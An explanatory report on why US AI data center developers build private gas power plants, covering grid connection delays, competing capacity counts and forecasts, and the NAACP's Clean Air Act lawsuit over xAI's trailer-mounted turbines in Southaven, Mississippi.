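# Private Gas Power Plants for AI Data Centers in the United States

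## Why data centers are building their own power plants

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that run day and night. The largest ones, where companies train and run AI models, can each draw a gigawatt (GW) of electricity or more. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Data center owners have traditionally bought their power from the local utility. In August 2026, however, the news agency AFP reported in *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* that US technology companies are increasingly building their own gas-fired power plants "to get online faster". AFP's figures came from the research firm Cleanview, which had counted about 60 data centers with such plans. Cleanview's list totaled 97 GW, but only about 2 GW was running at the time. Most of it belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI, which had trucked mobile turbines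 to a site in Memphis in 2024.

Large technology companies are building their own power plants to avoid the wait for a grid connection. Power from a private plant usually costs more than grid power because the plant needs spare machines to match the grid's reliability. The companies also have little desire to leave the grid. "They want grid reliability," Wooley, of the power developer Clearway, told Latitude Media.

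### The wait for a grid connection

A developer who wants grid power first sends the local utility a request that names the site, the number of megawatts and the date. Engineers then model how the new load would affect the grid. Supply and demand must match from second to second, and a single customer as large as a city can overload lines far from the site. Gillett explains in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (2026) that the study therefore has to establish how power flows will change and whether the grid needs upgrades. If it does, the developer posts security for the cost, and the utility orders large transformers, high-voltage breakers and sometimes a new transmission line. The developer gets full power once all the upgrades are in place.

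Builders can finish a data center sooner than a utility can finish the grid upgrades needed to power it. Participants repeatedly raised this mismatch in the discussions behind Idaho National Laboratory's *Bridging the Gap for Powering Data Centers* (2026). Michael Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, published by Cleanview, reports waits of up to seven years for grid power in Virginia's Data Center Alley. In March 2023, the utility AEP Ohio stopped signing agreements with new data centers while it studied how 30 GW of extra load would affect its network. It resumed in July 2025.

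Utilities also delay connections after promising a date. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a pattern familiar to developers in which a utility promises 500 MW for 2027, then moves the date to 2029 because it cannot get transformers and breakers sooner, and pays little or no penalty. In Virginia, the local utility told Vantage Data Centers that it could not connect the company's site for many years. Vantage brought in eight gas turbines and has run the site on them alone since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*.

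Many of the requests ahead of a developer in the queue will never become data centers. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) explains that utilities used to require only modest guarantees, so someone with a few million dollars could secure the prospect of a connection and sell the site at a profit. Serious developers also file too many requests, applying to several utilities at once because they cannot know which will answer first. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would get an answer sooner if all developers filed fewer requests, but no developer gains by doing so alone. It reports that AEP Ohio had requests for 35 GW in mid-2024, 68% of them from applicants who did not control the land.

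Texas is the extreme case. Large users had asked ERCOT, which operates the grid for most of the state, for 63 GW by the end of 2024 and 226 GW by November 2025, Latitude Media reported. By mid-2026 the total had passed 438 GW, nearly 90% of it for data centers. The grid's record demand, set in August 2023, is 85.5 GW, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026). The requests add up to about five times that record and are not a forecast of what Texas will use, but engineers still have to study them. In some places the network changes so fast that a study is out of date before they finish it.

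Grid operators and regulators are trying to shorten the process. In Texas, local transmission companies used to study large loads one at a time. Under the rule changes in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), ERCOT is moving to studying committed projects in batches and dividing the available transmission capacity among the projects in each batch. The first batch began in July 2026. In June FERC, the federal energy regulator, gave six other regional operators 60 days to defend their rules for large loads or propose new ones. Major operators filed proposals in November. PJM, whose grid covers much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, wants to review requests from loads and power plants together within a year, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026).

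Other measures are meant to deter speculators. AEP Ohio now makes new data centers pay for at least 85% of the capacity they requested, over 12 years. Texas regulators, by contrast, dropped a non-refundable connection fee from their draft rules in September (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Even a well-run queue would solve only part of the problem, because developers who got an answer within a year would still have to wait for transformers.

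Analysts also disagree about what the grid is short of. Gillett argues that the country has enough electricity and that the problem is connecting users and power plants to the grid. The median wait for a power plant to connect rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months by 2023. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect a shortage of generation as well. They calculate that by 2027 the US grid will have no spare capacity beyond peak demand and the required reserve, and they point to PJM's capacity auction for 2027–28, which fell about 6.5 GW short of the operator's target.

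Both views can be right, since a grid with ample power for most of the year may still run short on its worst days. If shortages occur only in a few peak hours, a data center that could cut its demand in those hours might join the grid without building a full-time gas plant. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues accept that such flexibility could free tens of gigawatts, but they doubt that it will come soon because of commercial and regulatory obstacles.

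### Behind the meter and off the grid

Equipment such as a gas turbine beside a data center is "behind the meter" when it is on the customer's side of the device that measures electricity passing between the site and the public grid. Power plants and lines on the grid's side are "in front of the meter." A site with a generator behind the meter may or may not have a working grid connection, so Holbrook and colleagues sort sites into four arrangements based on their grid connections.

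Traditionally, data centers are grid-supplied, drawing power from the public grid and starting their on-site generators only when it fails. A data center that runs its own plant in parallel with the grid can draw from both, in proportions that depend on the plant's size and the terms of the connection. An export-only site gets all its power from its own plant and may sell surplus power to the grid, but has no right to draw power from it. An off-grid site has no working grid connection.

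An export-only site is still electrically part of the grid, though it can look off-grid on paper because it buys no power. Its generators turn in step with all the others on the network, and their combined spinning mass helps steady the frequency when something fails.

Under the parallel arrangement, data centers that have both behind-the-meter generation and a grid connection can depend on their own plants to very different degrees. A data center that needs 1,000 MW, has 250 MW of its own generation and has the right to import the full 1,000 MW is an ordinary grid customer with a smaller bill. If it instead has 1,200 MW of generation and the right to import only 250 MW, it depends on its plant. If the whole plant stopped, its operators would have to find 750 MW elsewhere or shut down three quarters of the load.

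A site can also change arrangements. Many open off-grid and use their plants as bridge power, running the computers on them until the utility connection is ready and then keeping them as backup. xAI's first data center in Memphis has done this, and Vantage plans to do the same in Virginia. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues judge that most behind-the-meter plants are bridges, but a few developers plan to stay off the grid permanently.

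The press often calls plants "off-grid" when the sites already have a grid connection or expect one. AFP described the plants in Cleanview's figures as "off the grid", though Cleanview counts behind-the-meter generation whether or not the site has, or will get, a grid connection. *Silicon Valley is building a shadow power grid for data centers*, a Washington Post article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, lists a Meta site in El Paso among the off-grid projects. The plant there will run apart from the grid for its first five years, according to Thomas, but the local utility will then probably seek to connect it.

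Far fewer sites are designed to run mainly on their own power. Occam Edge tracks 12 such projects, with 10.6 GW of announced capacity, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). The two firms count differently, so one number cannot be subtracted from the other. Even a site that relies mainly on its own plant may keep a grid connection for emergencies.

### What an earlier opening is worth

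A company that waits for the grid gives up what its computers would have earned in the meantime. Pandey and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis in December 2025, put the revenue of an AI cloud, a business that rents out AI computing, at $10–12 million a year for each megawatt. For a 200 MW data center that opens six months early, the sum is:

200 MW × $10–12 million per MW per year × 0.5 years = $1.0–1.2 billion

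A signed contract provides a check on the rate. In September 2025, Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing in New Jersey. Thomas calculates that this comes to $11.6 million per megawatt per year.

By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that a plant able to run 1 GW of computing without the grid costs about $5 billion, and that the same gigawatt can bring in up to $100 billion a year from inference, which means using a trained model to answer users' requests. They put the gross margin on that revenue above 90%. At those rates, the plant would pay for itself in about 20 days, and a developer could pay double for it or accept much less efficient machines with little effect on its profits.

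One revenue figure is nearly ten times the other, partly because they are for different businesses. The cloud company rents machines to the AI developer, which uses them to produce answers it can sell. The cloud company's $10–12 billion in revenue is therefore a cost to the developer, and is about what the developer's costs would be at a 90% margin. The higher figure also applies only to a gigawatt used entirely to produce answers for sale. But Thomas observes that many of the largest sites with private plants are for customers who mainly want to train new models, because a training run can survive an interruption. Training brings in no money until the finished model goes on sale.

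SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest, since it sells data on power equipment and data centers to this industry. It has advocated on-site gas since before most analysts took it seriously. Its numbers may still be right, and the Nebius contract supports its lower estimate. The $100 billion estimate rests on the firm's own model of AI revenue, with no similar contract to support it, so the lower estimate is safer to use.

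Even the lower figure is revenue, though, and most of it has to pay for things other than electricity. Gillett puts the cost of the 1.2 GW campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abilene, Texas, at well over $40 billion. That is at least $33 million per megawatt, against $5 million for the power plant. If a 200 MW data center cost the same per megawatt and its owner wrote that off over five years, the length of the Nebius contract, six months of write-offs would come to about $670 million. That would leave about $330–530 million of the extra revenue, before gas, staff and interest, to cover a plant that costs about $1 billion. On this rough estimate, gaining half a year is not enough to justify a private plant. The developer would need to gain about eleven to eighteen months.

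The financial case for a private plant is stronger if the chips have already arrived. They cost the same whether or not they run, and they become outdated as newer ones come out. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, complained in November 2025 of chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". For a company in that position, nearly all the revenue from starting early is a gain. The plant also keeps some of its value once the grid connection arrives, since it can replace backup generators that would cost about $1 million per megawatt. However, under a fixed-term contract, a delay may only postpone the revenue, unless the customer leaves.

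The case for a private plant therefore depends largely on how long the developer would otherwise wait for grid power. If a utility quotes seven years, the case is strong even on cautious assumptions. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues find that, more typically, developers ask for their own plants to start in 2027–28, while grid dates slip toward 2030. Gaining two or three years would comfortably pay for the plant if it opens on time. But an air permit can take a year or more, and at the end of 2025 buyers of small and mid-sized turbines faced delivery times of roughly one to three years.

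The calculation also depends on customers continuing to pay these prices. Gas turbine makers have reason to be wary of relying on that. According to Pandey and colleagues, power companies ordered huge numbers of turbines between 1997 and 2002, partly because forecasters expected the internet to need vast amounts of electricity. GE shipped more than 60 GW in 2001, and orders dried up soon afterward. Christian Okoye, the founder of Occam Edge, uses the term "Dark Gigawatts", after "dark fiber", the unused fiber-optic cable left over from the same bust. A power plant that earns back its cost in two years could survive a slump in the third, but the data center campus beside it costs more than six times as much and needs demand to last longer. S&P Global Ratings recently cut Oracle's credit rating to one step above junk because of the company's spending on data centers, which includes on-site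 power.

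## How many plants are planned, under construction and running

In 2026, six organizations published counts of private power plants for data centers, with totals ranging from 56 GW to 189 GW. For comparison, US electricity demand peaked at 760 GW in 2025. The totals differ mainly because the organizations count different things. In every count, most of the capacity is only planned.

### How researchers find the plants

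The developer of a gas plant has to apply for an air permit long before the plant makes any electricity, and the application often lists the model and capacity of each turbine or engine. For Cleanview's reports, Thomas went through hundreds of permits, securities filings and utility filings, then checked satellite images to see whether work on the power plant had started. Press releases were a poor guide, because most of those he found in February promised a mix that included renewables, but about 75% of the equipment that Cleanview could identify ran on gas.

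The same records can reveal who is behind a project. In August 2026, Amazon filed three construction permits for data center buildings in Texas. Cleanview searched satellite images for the site, found land clearing at GW Ranch, and matched that location to an air permit for 35 gas turbines. Amazon then confirmed that it had bought the site (Thomas, *Amazon Is Behind One of the Largest Planned Gas Power Plants*, 2026).

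Other organizations rely on a similar mix of documents. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, uses permits, news reports and company announcements, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit, keeps a footnoted wiki page on each plant and updates its database twice a year. Its U.S. data include plants of 50 MW or more, according to Martos's *Betting big on data centers, U.S. now leads world* (2026). The Environmental Integrity Project, a pollution watchdog, published a separate list in July, *74 Gas Power Plants Proposed for U.S. Data Centers*. For *The AI Gas Rush* (2026), the environmental law group Earthjustice and a partner merged the lists of Cleanview, Global Energy Monitor and the Environmental Integrity Project, then checked the entries against permits and news reports.

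The totals have risen quickly. By Cleanview's count, developers announced nearly 57 GW across 39 projects in 2025 and another 26 GW across 11 projects in the first five months of 2026, so the average new project grew from about 1.5 GW to 2.4 GW. Global Energy Monitor's total nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, according to Martos's *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (2026). BloombergNEF counted 114 GW worldwide in March. By August it counted 126 GW in the United States alone, according to Day and Chediak's *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (2026).

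Announced capacity was over 115 GW as of October, according to a November MIT Technology Review article with Cleanview's most recent figures. Newsroom America summarized the article in *MIT Technology Review Reports Data Centers Turning to Off-Grid Gas Plants* (2026), and Le Fil IA's French summary, *Les centres de données se dotent de leurs propres centrales au gaz* (2026), attributes the total to Cleanview. S&P Global has also counted data centers that plan on-site generation, and DiChristopher and Staines (2026) reported its results.

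| Source | Date of count (2026) | What it covers | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, for Cleanview | February | US data centers planning their own generation, any energy source | Permits, filings, equipment deals | 46 sites, 56 GW |
| Thomas, for Cleanview | Mid-year | The same | Permits, filings, satellite images | 59 sites, about 90 GW |
| AFP, with Cleanview data | August | The same, into the early 2030s | The same | About 60 sites, 97 GW |
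| Newsroom America, with Cleanview data | October | US gas plants for data centers | The same, with a status for each generating unit | More than 100 plants, over 115 GW |
| Bloomberg Law, with BloombergNEF data | March | On-site gas at data centers worldwide | Permits, news, announcements | 115 projects, 114 GW |
| Day and Chediak, with BloombergNEF data | August | On-site gas in 22 US states | The same | 99 plants, 126 GW |
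| DiChristopher and Staines, for S&P Global | End of March | North American data centers planning on-site generation, any energy source | S&P's project tracking | 130 projects, 186 GW of data center capacity |
| Environmental Integrity Project | July | US gas plants connected directly to data centers | The group's own research | 74 plants, 143 GW |
| Martos, for Global Energy Monitor | Mid-year | US gas plants for data centers, not yet running | Documents cited plant by plant | 189 GW |
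| Earthjustice | October | US gas plants for data centers | Merged lists, checked against permits | 177 GW |

### Why the totals differ

S&P Global's 186 GW measures data centers, while Global Energy Monitor's similar figure of 189 GW measures power plants. S&P added up the full size of every campus that plans some generation of its own. A campus that needs 1,000 MW and plans 250 MW of generators adds 1,000 MW to S&P's total but only 250 MW to the other totals. S&P also covered every energy source, although DiChristopher and Staines note that gas would fuel more than 80% of the on-site generation.

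Global Energy Monitor's gas-only figure is about twice Cleanview's figure for all energy sources at the same time of year, even though Global Energy Monitor leaves out plants under 50 MW and plants already running. One likely cause is that the two organizations count different shares of a project's planned capacity. For example, Joule Capital Partners, which is developing a campus in Utah, has a deal for 4 GW of engines and plans to have 1.4 GW running by 2027, 5.8 GW by 2029 and 12 GW by 2032. A researcher could reasonably count any of these four figures.

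GW Ranch presents a similar choice. Its 35 turbines have a combined nameplate capacity of 7.65 GW, the most they could produce at full output, but the permit also gives a nominal delivered output of 5 GW. A few such choices can change a national total substantially. Earthjustice lists nine projects of 4.5 GW or more, which account for at least 40 GW of its 177 GW. Its merged list is also smaller than Global Energy Monitor's alone, so Earthjustice evidently dropped or reduced some entries.

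A stricter count would include only equipment that developers have ordered or hold permits for. In mid-2026 Cleanview could identify the manufacturer of about 27 GW of permitted or installed machines, less than a third of its 90 GW total. Another measure is the final investment decision, the point at which an owner commits to paying for a plant, which the International Energy Agency tracks. Between the start of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, US data centers building their own plants committed more to new gas turbines than any country except the United States itself, according to Carbon Brief's *AI boom means US is now 'investing more' in fossil-fuel power*. These commitments suggest that the trend is not all hype, even if most of the announced capacity never gets built.

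### Plans and plants

Of the 59 sites in Cleanview's mid-2026 report, 33 existed only as announcements or early plans. These accounted for 53.3 GW, or 60% of the total capacity. Another 16 sites, with 32.5 GW, had permits. Six, with 1.1 GW, had power plants under construction, and four, with 2.0 GW, were running. The running plants were at xAI's two sites near Memphis (1,498 MW), OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, where the first turbines were running (360 MW), and Vantage's site in Virginia (132 MW).

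By November, Cleanview counted 4.9 GW running and 15.8 GW under construction, Newsroom America reported. That is about two and a half times the running capacity in the mid-year report and fourteen times the capacity under construction.

Part of the jump comes from a change of method. Thomas announced in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (2026) that in October Cleanview replaced its occasional reports with a tracker that it updates daily. The tracker gives each generating unit a status. When the first 400 MW of engines go up at a 4 GW campus, for instance, Cleanview can now list those engines as under construction and the other 3.6 GW as permitted. The tracker also counts plants, whereas the earlier reports counted data centers, so the rise from 59 to more than 100 does not mean that the number of sites nearly doubled.

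Even before the change, Cleanview used "under construction" in two ways. In its mid-year breakdown, the term referred to power plants, and the total was 1.1 GW. The same report's forecast for 2027 counted 7.8 GW of projects as "under construction" because it applied the term to the whole data center. At Project Frontier in Texas, five data center buildings were going up, but satellite images showed no generators.

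Thomas wrote in October that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled since the mid-year report. Quadrupling the published 1.1 GW gives only 4.4 GW, so the 15.8 GW figure has two possible explanations. Thomas may have been comparing with a mid-year figure recalculated under the new method, which would have to be about 4 GW. About 3 GW of the increase would then be reclassification, and nearly 12 GW would have entered construction after the report. Alternatively, Thomas may have been comparing with the published 1.1 GW, in which case more than 11 GW was added to the category in the five weeks before the November article. Most of that would be reclassification, since developers are unlikely to have started building so much in five weeks.

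Other counts suggest that the total depends heavily on how "under construction" is defined. BloombergNEF already counted about 7.5 GW under construction in March. Global Energy Monitor counted 16.9 GW at mid-year, according to Jaffe (2026), when Cleanview counted 1.1 GW. Some of the plants in Cleanview's new figure had therefore probably met a looser definition by summer, so the fourteenfold rise in its count does not measure how fast developers are building.

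The increase in running capacity is easier to believe. Thomas reported that it had nearly doubled by October, which would bring the mid-year figure to just under 4 GW. One of the largest new plants, a set of gas engines at Novva's site in West Jordan, Utah, started up with almost no press coverage, and Thomas had not named it among the year's biggest expected additions. Perhaps 2 GW of the 2.9 GW gain is capacity that began running after the mid-year report. The rest could have started even later, or could come from the change of method.

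### Forecasts for 2027 and beyond

In June, Thomas expected about 3 GW to be running by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW by the end of 2027. For the upper figure, Thomas assumed that every project with a signed tenant would open on schedule. It combines 7.8 GW at data centers already under construction with 2.9 GW at sites that have a customer but a less certain timetable. The lower figure is for a scenario in which many projects face the kind of permit and pipeline problems that have delayed sites in New Jersey and New Mexico.

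Cleanview counted 4.9 GW running by November, which was above the year-end forecast and close to the low case of 5 GW for the end of 2027. The new method may account for part of that, but the low case now looks too pessimistic. The high case still has weak points. Nearly half of its new capacity would come from two OpenAI projects, Frontier in Texas and Jupiter in New Mexico, and Thomas thought Jupiter would probably not be complete until 2028. Another 1.35 GW is for Microsoft at the Monarch campus in West Virginia, which depends on more Caterpillar piston engines than anyone has run at one site.

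Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues are more bullish. They expect behind-the-meter plants to power well over half of new US data centers from 2028, and the market for the equipment to pass 50 GW a year by 2029. They get these figures by estimating how much of the demand from new data centers the grid can't meet. In their model, annual data center additions grow from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW by 2030. The grid gains only about 15 GW of reliable capacity a year, rising to more than 20 GW by the end of the decade, and other customers need some of it.

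A forecast made this way is sensitive to errors in the demand forecast. Suppose the grid could supply 20 GW of new data centers in 2030. If developers then added 50 GW instead of 84 GW, or 40% less, the need for private power would fall by 53%, from 64 GW to 30 GW.

S&P Global expects much less, with on-site plants serving 22–32 GW of data center demand in North America by the end of the decade, or about 12–17% of the capacity at the 130 projects it tracks. SemiAnalysis expects the industry to buy more equipment than that in 2029 alone, though some of it would be spare machines.

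Past completion rates support the lower estimate. Thomas told Axios for *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* that about 30% of proposed US gas plants have ended up running, but expects only 20–25% of the current proposals to do so because many depend on uncertain data centers. At that rate, 23–29 GW of Cleanview's 115 GW would end up running, which is close to S&P's range, or 38–47 GW of Global Energy Monitor's 189 GW. Both results may be too high, because Thomas's rate covers all proposed gas plants, including those for the public grid, and the data center projects are at an earlier stage. In Global Energy Monitor's data, about 9% of the capacity for data centers is under construction, compared with 19% of the rest.

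Many projects will fail because their developers never meant to build all of them. Thomas notes that a developer may pursue several sites but intend to use only one, much as others file duplicate requests with utilities. Others will fail for lack of money. Fermi America says on its website that Project Matador, its campus near Amarillo, Texas, is under construction. But according to Cleanview, satellite images showed no noticeable work there for months, because the company had no tenant and could not raise money without one. A project without a tenant may still find one. Homer City, a planned 4.5 GW plant in Pennsylvania, had not announced a tenant by June, but in August Amazon confirmed that it was in talks with the developers.

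Turbine shortages and local moratoriums add to the risk, according to Martos, and the governor of Texas has announced a pause in data center approvals. In PJM's territory, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report, about 24 GW of power projects have collapsed since 2020 even after signing final grid connection agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas. The main causes were permit denials, late equipment and failed financing, which private plants also face even though they avoid the grid queue.

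### Where the plants are

Texas leads every count. It had more than 40 GW of the 97 GW that Cleanview counted in August, AFP reported, and more than a third of the projects that BloombergNEF tracks. Of the 74 plants the Environmental Integrity Project counted, 32 are in Texas, 10 in Ohio, seven in Pennsylvania and four each in West Virginia and Wyoming. BloombergNEF found projects in 22 states, including Alaska and Georgia, but five states held 83% of the capacity in Cleanview's mid-year count. Oil & Gas Watch's *AI boom makes U.S. top builder of new gas-fired power plants* (2026) gives a larger figure for Texas, 122 GW, which covers all planned gas plants, including those that would supply the public grid.

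Thomas attributes the pattern to nearby gas and to rules that favor fast construction. Texas has the Permian Basin and a dense pipeline network, while Ohio and Pennsylvania have the Utica and Marcellus shales. A 2025 Ohio law created a 45-day approval process for behind-the-meter plants, with no public notice or hearing. In Wyoming, some developers choose existing industrial parks because a project there can skip an 18-month state review. New Mexico lets operators of private microgrids bypass the state's renewable energy requirements.

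Air quality rules affect where developers build within a state. The Dallas–Fort Worth region does not meet the federal ozone standard, so a new plant inside its boundary would face a slower permit process and might need stronger pollution controls. Better Data Center Project's *Where is "Bring Your Own Power" being built?* (2026) shows four gas projects for data centers just outside the boundary, all within five miles of it.

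Plants running or under construction are concentrated in different places from those still being planned. At mid-year Ohio had the most capacity under construction, 736 MW at sites for Meta and the developer EdgeConneX. The only plant running in Texas was in Abilene, and xAI's two sites are on either side of the Tennessee-Mississippi border.

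## xAI in Memphis and Southaven: turbines installed before permits

About three quarters of the private capacity that Cleanview counted as running in mid-2026 belonged to xAI. The company develops the Grok chatbot and has been part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. It has one plant in Memphis, Tennessee, and another just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. It got power early partly because it started dozens of gas turbines without air permits. Mississippi's regulator allowed this at Southaven, reasoning that the turbines sat on trailers and would leave within a year. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued, and in October 2026 a federal judge rejected the regulator's reasoning.

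### From Memphis to Southaven

xAI opened its first large data center, Colossus 1, in Memphis in 2024, using rented turbines that arrived on trucks. The following year, people in Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood nearby, campaigned against the turbines, which had no air permits, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026). Shelby County, which includes Memphis, has since given xAI a permit for 15 turbines. Under the permit, the turbines must have selective catalytic reduction (SCR), a system that adds ammonia to the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst. This turns most of the nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog, into nitrogen and water. The NAACP appealed against the permit, but the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot in December 2025, by six votes to one, according to *Primary documents*, an anonymous online collection of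 records.

In July 2025 an xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought land in Southaven, about a mile from a second data center, Colossus 2. The power plant there is subject to Mississippi's rules, although the computers are in Tennessee. On July 25 an xAI vice president told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that the company planned to start with temporary gas turbines. Four days later the department replied in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines needed no air permit, because each would remain on a flatbed trailer and stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes the letter and traces the plant's growth from aerial photographs and company records.

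xAI had 18 turbines in place by the end of August, and all 18 were powering the data center by November. Nine more arrived by December. The 27 turbines had a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, or about 18 MW each. xAI added six more in the spring of 2026, and by June court filings put the number at 57, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). By October it was 69, as Lin (2026) reported in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*.

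xAI presented these machines as a stopgap until it could build a permanent plant on the same land. MZX applied for a permit for that plant in August 2025. In March 2026 the state approved 41 turbines, with a capacity of about 1.2 GW, to supply both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, according to Gizmodo's *xAI Got Sued Over Its Gas Turbines So It Naturally Added More*. The review took less than seven months, which is quick for a plant of this size. But xAI does not expect to finish the plant until early 2027, DeSoto County News reported, so the permit was only part of the wait that the temporary turbines let it avoid.

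The state's 12-month limit began to run out before the permanent turbines were ready. Lin reported that in July 2026 the department let xAI run some of the temporary turbines for another five months. With that extension, a turbine installed in August 2025 could run until about January 2027.

The limit also applies to each turbine, not to the site. A turbine that arrived in April 2026 could stay until the following spring without an extension, and a company that kept replacing its trailer-mounted turbines could run a power plant indefinitely. The NAACP's lawyers call this a perpetual exemption "on an installment plan".

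### When a turbine on a trailer needs a permit

The Clean Air Act leaves most permitting to the states. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much of each common pollutant outdoor air may contain, and each state writes an implementation plan for staying within the limits. Once EPA approves a plan, federal officials and private citizens can enforce it in federal court. A state agency applying its plan is therefore also applying federal law, and a federal judge can overrule the agency.

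Mississippi's plan requires a permit before anyone starts building a new stationary source of air pollution. A source that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year needs a stricter permit. To get one, the owner must install the best available pollution controls and show by computer modeling that the source's emissions will not raise pollution in the surrounding air above federal limits. The plan exempts "mobile sources" but does not define the term.

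EPA's regulations define mobile sources as motor vehicles, nonroad vehicles and nonroad engines. A gas turbine on a trailer can't drive itself and carries nothing, so it could only be a nonroad engine. Federal rules put some portable engines in that category, such as a diesel generator towed to a building site, if they stay in one place for less than 12 months. Mississippi's letter to xAI used much the same test but cited no rule for it.

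But an engine cannot be a nonroad engine if it is subject to EPA's performance standards for new stationary equipment. Those standards cover any stationary gas turbine that can burn at least 10 million British thermal units (Btu) of fuel an hour, enough to generate roughly 1 MW. xAI's turbines average about 18 times that output, so the remaining question is whether a turbine on a trailer counts as stationary.

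EPA published revised standards for gas turbines in January 2026. Under the rule, a turbine is stationary if it is "not self-propelled or intended to be propelled while performing its function", even if it is mounted on a vehicle or trailer to make it portable. EPA added that it had historically regulated portable turbines as stationary sources rather than nonroad engines.

EPA's January rule changed less than environmental groups have suggested. It sets emission standards, while the duty to get a permit comes from Mississippi's plan. Its sentence about vehicles was already in the older standards, which the NAACP quotes in its complaint. A caption in Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* nevertheless describes the rule as a ruling that such turbines need permits before they can run, and *Primary documents* describes it as closing a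 loophole. The distinction matters for the lawsuit because xAI installed its first 27 turbines before the rule came out. If EPA had changed the law in January, xAI could argue that those turbines had been legal when they arrived.

Calling the turbines "mobile" is hard to defend. Some of the Southaven turbines are the same model that Shelby County licensed as a stationary source less than ten miles away. Each is nearly 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds. The NAACP's engineering expert found that xAI had put its turbines on concrete pads and run gas, water and power lines to each.

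xAI's stronger point is that the turbines really are temporary, since it has a permit for their replacements. But Mississippi's plan already provides for facilities that stay only briefly at a site. It lets the state issue a single permit that covers several locations, so that the owner does not need a new one for each move. That would make little sense if a short stay were enough to avoid a permit altogether.

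### The lawsuit and the government's attempt to end it

The Clean Air Act allows citizen suits, in which private parties sue polluters directly. On April 14, 2026, after the required 60 days' notice, the NAACP and its Mississippi conference sued xAI and MZX in federal court. They accuse the companies of building the plant without a construction permit, building a major source without the stricter permit and its controls, and breaking the rules on toxic pollutants such as formaldehyde. In May they asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continues.

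The NAACP also wants civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or up to about $45 million for a violation that lasted a year. At the cloud rental rates Pandey and colleagues reported, $10–12 million per megawatt, 495 MW of computing would bring in about $5–6 billion in the same year. The penalties could be many times larger if the court counted each turbine separately, but an order to switch the turbines off would still be the greater threat to xAI.

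xAI asked the court to dismiss the case in June. It argued that the turbines are mobile sources under Mississippi's regulations, and that an abrupt loss of power would cause Grok largely to stop working, according to MLex's *X Corp. moves to dismiss US case over gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026). It also argued that the NAACP could not sue on behalf of its members and that the act gives states the main responsibility for meeting air quality standards, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). A further argument was that citizen suits are unconstitutional because only the executive branch may enforce federal law.

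xAI's position is somewhat fair, since the company asked the regulator before it installed anything and got a written answer. Mississippi still defends that answer and maintains that the turbines comply with its rules. But xAI proposed the exemption itself, and the NAACP's lawyers argue that the Clean Air Act holds even owners who believed they were complying liable.

On the same day, the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it. Under the act, the United States may intervene in a citizen suit "as a matter of right at any time". The department's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argues that an intervenor has the same rights as the original plaintiff, and that a plaintiff may drop a case before the defendant has answered the complaint. It adds that the Constitution gives the president the power to enforce federal law, so a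 private group should not be able to seek penalties for the Treasury when the government does not want them. None of the motion's main arguments depends on whether the turbines are mobile. *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that EPA's January rule appears to contradict the government's position in the case.

The department also told the court that Grok was vital to national security. Cameron Stanley, the military's chief digital and AI officer, said it was one of only three advanced models suitable for critical work on both secret and top-secret networks. He said it had helped US forces hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the war with Iran. But the department's lawyers argued that judges should not review the government's reasons for dropping a case.

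Their closest precedent was *Polansky*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision that allowed the government to dismiss a whistleblower's fraud case. The NAACP replied that the False Claims Act, under which whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf, is worded quite differently from the Clean Air Act. The Clean Air Act also blocks a citizen suit if EPA or the state has already sued the polluter and is pursuing the case diligently. It would be odd for Congress to have written that condition if the government could block a citizen suit without enforcing the law.

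### What the judge has decided

By September 18 the judge, Debra Brown, had not ruled on the government's request. The Justice Department treated the delay as a refusal, appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, and asked it to pause the case. xAI supported the pause in a brief, writing that "the American military relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict". The Fifth Circuit refused to pause the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026), and Brown later held that the appeal was premature.

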